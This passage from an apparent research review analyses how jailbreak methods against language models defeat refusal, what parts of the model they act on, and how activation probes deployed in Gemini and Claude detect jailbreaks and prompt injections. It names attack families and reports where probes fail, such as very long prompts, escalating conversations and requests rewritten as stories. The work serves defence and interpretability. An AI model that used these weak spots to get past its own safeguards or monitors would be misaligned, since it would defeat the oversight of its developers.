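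| Prompt | Agreement head, 7B | Refusal head, 7B | Agreement head, 13B | Refusal head, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Rewriting inside an ordinary task | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Layered fictional scenario | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
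| Code obfuscation | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Evolved templates, first method | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Evolved templates, second method | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

He, Xu and colleagues report that every jailbreak method suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head, but their own figures don't support this. In the 7-billion-parameter model, optimised suffixes and rewriting by a second model left the refusal head fully active, while the evolved templates barely affected the agreement head. The effects also varied by model. Rewriting inside an ordinary task and code obfuscation weakened the refusal head in both Llama-2 models but left it at full strength in Vicuna 7B.

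Two things could explain why a refusal head stays active in a successful jailbreak. In some of these jailbreaks, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The head also contributes only part of the refusal signal, so the total signal could fall while the head stays active. Arditi and colleagues found that one optimised suffix lowered the total signal in a small Qwen model.

The study also reports that jailbreaks the probes scored as more harmless tended to shift the two heads further, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some of that agreement comes from the method itself, because the heads add their output to the same activations that the probes read, and the researchers picked the two words using the probes' directions.

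### A detector for jailbreak prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained simple classifiers that separated jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones in eight models. The classifiers probably detect the kind of text people write when they attempt a jailbreak, rather than a mechanism that jailbreaks share. They distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, not successful attacks from failed ones, and they also worked in base models, which have no refusal training to defeat.

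The study did not test types of attack that were absent from training. The test prompts came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks. Most of the study's jailbreak prompts assign the model a persona or tell it to ignore its rules, and none use optimised suffixes.

Kadali and Papalexakis also had a model skip the layers where the jailbreak signal was strongest. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting those that got garbled replies, and preserved 94 of 100 replies to harmless prompts. They used a version of Llama-3.1 8B that someone had already edited to remove its refusals, so the result is weak evidence about how jailbreaks get past a working refusal mechanism.

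### Whether the findings conflict

Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues draw opposite conclusions, but both sets of results could come from the same model. Suppose one attack disguises the harm in a request, another captures attention at the template tokens, and a third passes its text off as the model's own reasoning. If all three leave the refusal signal too weak when the reply begins, pushing the model towards refusal would stop them all, as in the steering experiments. But a probe trained on the first two might learn only the traces those two leave in the prompt, and then fail on the third.

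Jailbreaks that work for different reasons can therefore share a last step. They almost certainly do, because every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering a request it would otherwise refuse. The claim that jailbreaks share one mechanism is informative only if they also share an earlier step, such as changing the model's judgement of harm.

The evidence that jailbreaks converge early is mixed. Harmfulness accounts for much of the transfer between jailbreak vectors, but Chua and colleagues found that persona framing can leave the harm signal active, while code obfuscation nearly removes it. Attacks seem to take several routes to a weak refusal signal or a response that starts by agreeing. Even the late stages may vary, because the seven methods affected the two attention heads very differently.

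### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism would be an intervention that is developed on some families of attack and also blocks other families, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Kirch and colleagues left one attack method at a time out of the training data, so close relatives of that method could remain in it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assigns each attack to only one mechanism. Researchers could use a scheme like this to leave out a whole family.

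Some of the harmless requests should use the same attack templates. If the intervention makes the model refuse those requests, the refusal is a response to the template rather than to harm. Researchers should also compare the intervention with an equally strong push along the ordinary refusal direction. If that push works just as well, the attacks may have nothing in common except that they prevent refusal.

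Chua and colleagues came fairly close to this standard by training the harm and refusal signals together, but their method helped much less against code obfuscation, so at least one family of jailbreaks may need a different defence.

Limiting how strongly a user's text can influence the template tokens stops many optimised suffixes, and keeping a model near its usual character reduces harmful replies to persona framing. Researchers could test both methods on both kinds of attack in the same model. If each method worked only on its own kind, that would be evidence that the two kinds depend on different parts of the model, even if both end with a weak refusal signal.

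## Whether the experiments support the explanations, and whether they hold for deployed models

Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from reading or changing a model's activations. An explanation of jailbreaks based on an internal signal can make three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The signal is readable, so a probe can use it to predict whether a request is harmful or whether the model will refuse.
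- Changing the signal is enough to change the model's behaviour.
- Real jailbreaks succeed by changing the signal.

A study can show that changing a signal inside a model is enough to stop it refusing without showing that jailbreaks change that signal. For example, if a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is stronger than a separate agreement signal, weakening the refusal signal could stop it refusing, but a jailbreak might work by strengthening the agreement signal instead.

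| Invented case | Refusal signal | Agreement signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | 2 | Refuses |
| Same request, with the refusal signal lowered by a researcher | 1 | 2 | Answers |
| Jailbreak A | 5 | 6 | Answers |
| Jailbreak B | 4 | 6 | Answers |
| Jailbreak C | 3 | 4 | Answers |

The researcher's edit does cause the model to answer, but jailbreak A works without changing the refusal signal. Jailbreak B lowers the signal, but the model would still answer if the signal were restored to 5, so a researcher who measured only the signal would wrongly attribute the jailbreak to suppression. With jailbreak C, restoring either the refusal signal to 5 or the agreement signal to 2 brings the refusal back, so neither change alone explains the jailbreak.

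Some published results resemble these cases. Yin, Han and Li suppressed attention heads to stop refusals, an intervention much like the researcher's edit. In *JailbreakLens*, some successful jailbreaks left the main refusal head fully active, as in jailbreak A, although one head supplies only part of the signal.

### Pushing activations too far

A model's later layers have learned to handle the activations that real text produces. Suppose real prompts give refusal scores between 0 and 6. Raising the score to 20 might make the model refuse everything, but this wouldn't show how the model responds to the difference between scores of 2 and 5.

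A random push of the same length is a weak control, though researchers often use it. If activations have n entries, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/√n along any given direction. With 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, so a random push of length 10 typically moves the refusal score by about 0.16. Almost any direction taken from real prompts could have more effect than that. A better control would be a push along a real but unrelated difference, such as that between cooking questions and sport questions.

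Researchers can also keep the edit within the normal range. Stolfo and colleagues raised a score only to the level usual for prompts that contain the instruction, and Lu and colleagues set a minimum score close to the average for default replies.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Even a value copied from a real run along one direction can produce an abnormal activation overall. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can happen when the direction combines a part of the activation that carries information but has no effect with a part that has an effect but normally carries no information.

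For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when the user asks for French and −1 when the user asks for German, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every real prompt, but if it were positive, a later layer would make the model answer in French. A different component normally determines the language.

A researcher patches the direction halfway between the two entries, (0.71, 0.71). Along this direction, the French activation, (1, 0), scores 0.71, and the German one, (−1, 0), scores −0.71. To give the German activation the French score, the patch adds 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1). The result is about (0, 1), and the model writes French. The direction predicts the language, and patching it changes the language, but the model doesn't normally use this direction to choose which language to write.

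Copying the whole activation reveals the problem. It changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which leaves the second entry at 0 and has no effect. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, the patch may have activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Ablation carries the same risk. Removing this direction from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the unused entry changes too. A difference in means is less vulnerable, because an entry that is 0 for every prompt adds nothing to the difference. In this example it would give the direction (1, 0), and patching along that direction would do nothing. Directions found by optimisation, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, are more vulnerable because the search selects any direction that changes the output.

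### Several circuits for one task

Even when an intervention keeps the model's internal state close to normal, it may identify only one of several sets of components that would pass the same test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. Their main task used unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

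They searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections:

penalty = (sum of the probabilities of keeping connections already used) / (number of connections in the model)

The first set had 1,158 of the roughly 32,500 connections, and the second had 1,289. Both sets produced the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When they found 20 sets this way, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

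Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active during normal operation, but their results don't fully support this. When they removed the first set of connections, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing. The rest of the model still contained 93% of the second set, which had worked perfectly alone. The missing 7% may have been essential, or other connections may have interfered. Either way, the full model may not rely on a set that works in isolation.

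The smallest set they found had only three connections and chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The connections led from the input through the first feed-forward layer to one late attention head, and from there to the output. This circuit could be using a shortcut. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence and the right name once, so a head could favour the right name by attending equally to every word and lowering a name's score each time it appears. The full model could solve the task differently.

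The number of alternatives also depends on how strict the test is. With one search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the test only required the right name, and by 34% when it required matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The way researchers remove connections also affects the size of the circuit. Another method kept an average of 353 connections when it replaced the removed ones with activations from a different prompt, but 2,195 when it set them to zero.

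The study did not test refusal or instruction following. If its finding extends to them, the attention heads and features that researchers have linked to refusal may be only one of several sets that can produce it. Superadditivity makes lists of these heads and features even less reliable. A shared refusal direction is easier to reconcile with many circuits, because different heads can write along the same direction.

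### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Features from sparse autoencoders need a further check, because a feature's name may not match its effect. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reexamined the case against using these features for steering. That case comes mainly from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model include a concept, such as baseball, in its replies. Sparse autoencoders did worse on it than simple baselines, and prompting worked best.

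In this test, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency (a), following the request (b) and including the concept (c). The overall score is:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. So if a strong push makes the model include the concept but ruins the grammar, the output scores badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen tested Gemma 2 9B with a different way of naming features. They matched each feature to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original benchmark had used the same strength for all of them. To steer, they set a feature to a fixed strength s:

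x′ = x + (s − a) f

Here, a is the feature's current strength and f is its direction. The formula preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder did not rebuild.

On several forums, steering scored below prompting but about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier to include.

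Steering was rated almost as high as prompting for including the concept, so most of the selected features had roughly the effect their names implied, even though steering made other aspects of the reply worse. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

So a feature's name may be right even if steering with it works poorly. When steering works well, the model may still use the feature differently on ordinary prompts. A set of features may also be incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work that found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

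### Model size and architecture

Many of the models in these studies date from 2023 or 2024, and larger or newer ones may work differently. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, in which each attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which several heads share them. According to Venkatesh, most leading deployed models share keys and values in this or a similar way.

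The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to destroy 80% of a model's performance on each task.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives an object | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Performance seems to depend on fewer heads in Qwen, but the counts may not be comparable. In Qwen2.5 7B, seven heads share each set of values, so removing one set affects all seven. In the two Qwen models shown, the most important head for names and facts was in the first layer. Removing it could disrupt the whole model rather than one circuit, and a control that removes heads from other layers doesn't rule this out.

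The model families also differ in their training data, so the study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The paper's text gives eight heads for fact recall in the smallest Qwen model, but a table gives one. None of the tasks involved refusal, so it remains unclear whether refusal depends on a few heads in newer models too.

### Probes in Gemini

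Developers already use activation probes to monitor commercial models. These probes read activations that the model computes anyway, so they add very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that the company has deployed in Gemini.

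The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts that differed from the training data. They compared the probes with language models instructed to classify the same prompts. The simple probe in the table gives each token a linear score and averages the scores.

| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
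| Short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that escalate | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

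The simple probe misses attacks in long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens, so the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 5 and each harmless one scores −1. A 20-token prompt with 10 harmful tokens averages 2, but a 1,000-token prompt with the same 10 averages −0.94.

The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. If the 10 harmful tokens are next to each other, the highest average in the example is 5 at either length. But a long prompt has more windows that could score high by chance. A related probe that kept the highest scores of single tokens flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

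Kramár and colleagues estimate that probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. They also tried using a probe first and sending only the cases it was uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One combination had a lower overall error than using Flash for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. They warn that their techniques do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

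### Probes in Claude

Anthropic has combined a probe with a separate classifier to block requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads activations from the whole exchange, including the reply as the model writes it. If its score is high enough, a second model also classifies the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

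final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers did.

Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious jailbreak, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the previous system, so the rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. A single jailbreak is too little data to measure the new rate precisely, but the system's low compute use and low refusal rate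 are well supported.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar arrangement for detecting cyberattacks, in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic also uses prompt injection probes to inspect tool outputs before Claude acts on them.

Anthropic tested these injection probes on coding tasks using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table gives results for models that reasoned before acting.

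| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | With probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

The probes stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but made little difference for Mythos 5. When Opus 5 controlled a computer through its graphical interface without reasoning first, attacks succeeded 0.39% of the time without probes and 0.43% with them. Most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on coding tasks came from the model itself. These results don't show how often the probes flag harmless tool outputs.

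### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts, there are 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless prompts. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless prompts:

share of flags that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

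Only about 1 flag in 106 marks a real attack. If the false-alarm rate were 0.05%, the detector would flag about 500 harmless prompts, and about 1 flag in 6 would mark a real attack.

A second check helps for the same reason. Suppose another detector with the original error rates examines only the flagged prompts. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it flags about 90 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, so nearly half of the prompts flagged by both are attacks. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a harmless question about explosives could trigger both detectors. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less closely with a separate classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. This may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

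### Whether a working detector confirms an explanation

The production probes are good evidence that information about harm is readable in recent commercial models. The Gemini results also suggest that the selected probe detects more than a prompt's topic, since it caught about 91% of short attack requests but flagged only about 7% of harmless security questions.

The same results fit some findings about jailbreaks in open models. The selected probe missed 8.58% of plain harmful requests but only 2.41% of the same requests after the researchers applied known jailbreaks. Information about harm may remain in the model under these jailbreaks, as Zhao and colleagues found for optimised suffixes, but the probe could also be detecting the unusual style of a jailbreak. It missed 42.46% of the requests that a model had rewritten as stories, which fits the finding that rewriting can weaken the harm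 signal. These error rates combine attacks that got past Gemini's own refusals with attacks that did not, so they can't be used to link the probe's score to why an attack succeeds.

A detector can also work without finding the signal that controls refusal. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the judgements of another classifier, and it worked best when it read every layer. Such a probe could detect a single direction in one layer that controls refusal, but it could also combine many clues that have no effect on refusal. The best Gemini probes were nonlinear, so their success doesn't show that the model represents harm along a single direction.

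When a detector fails, as Kirch and colleagues' probes did on new attacks, the failure is equally hard to interpret. The simple Gemini probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averaged over all the tokens, even though the activations still contained the information.

A developer would need to intervene in the deployed model to connect a production probe with an explanation of jailbreaks. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku for one obfuscated request by activating individual features. Restoring the probe's score during a jailbreak would be harder if the probe reads every layer, because changing an early layer also changes the activations in all later layers.
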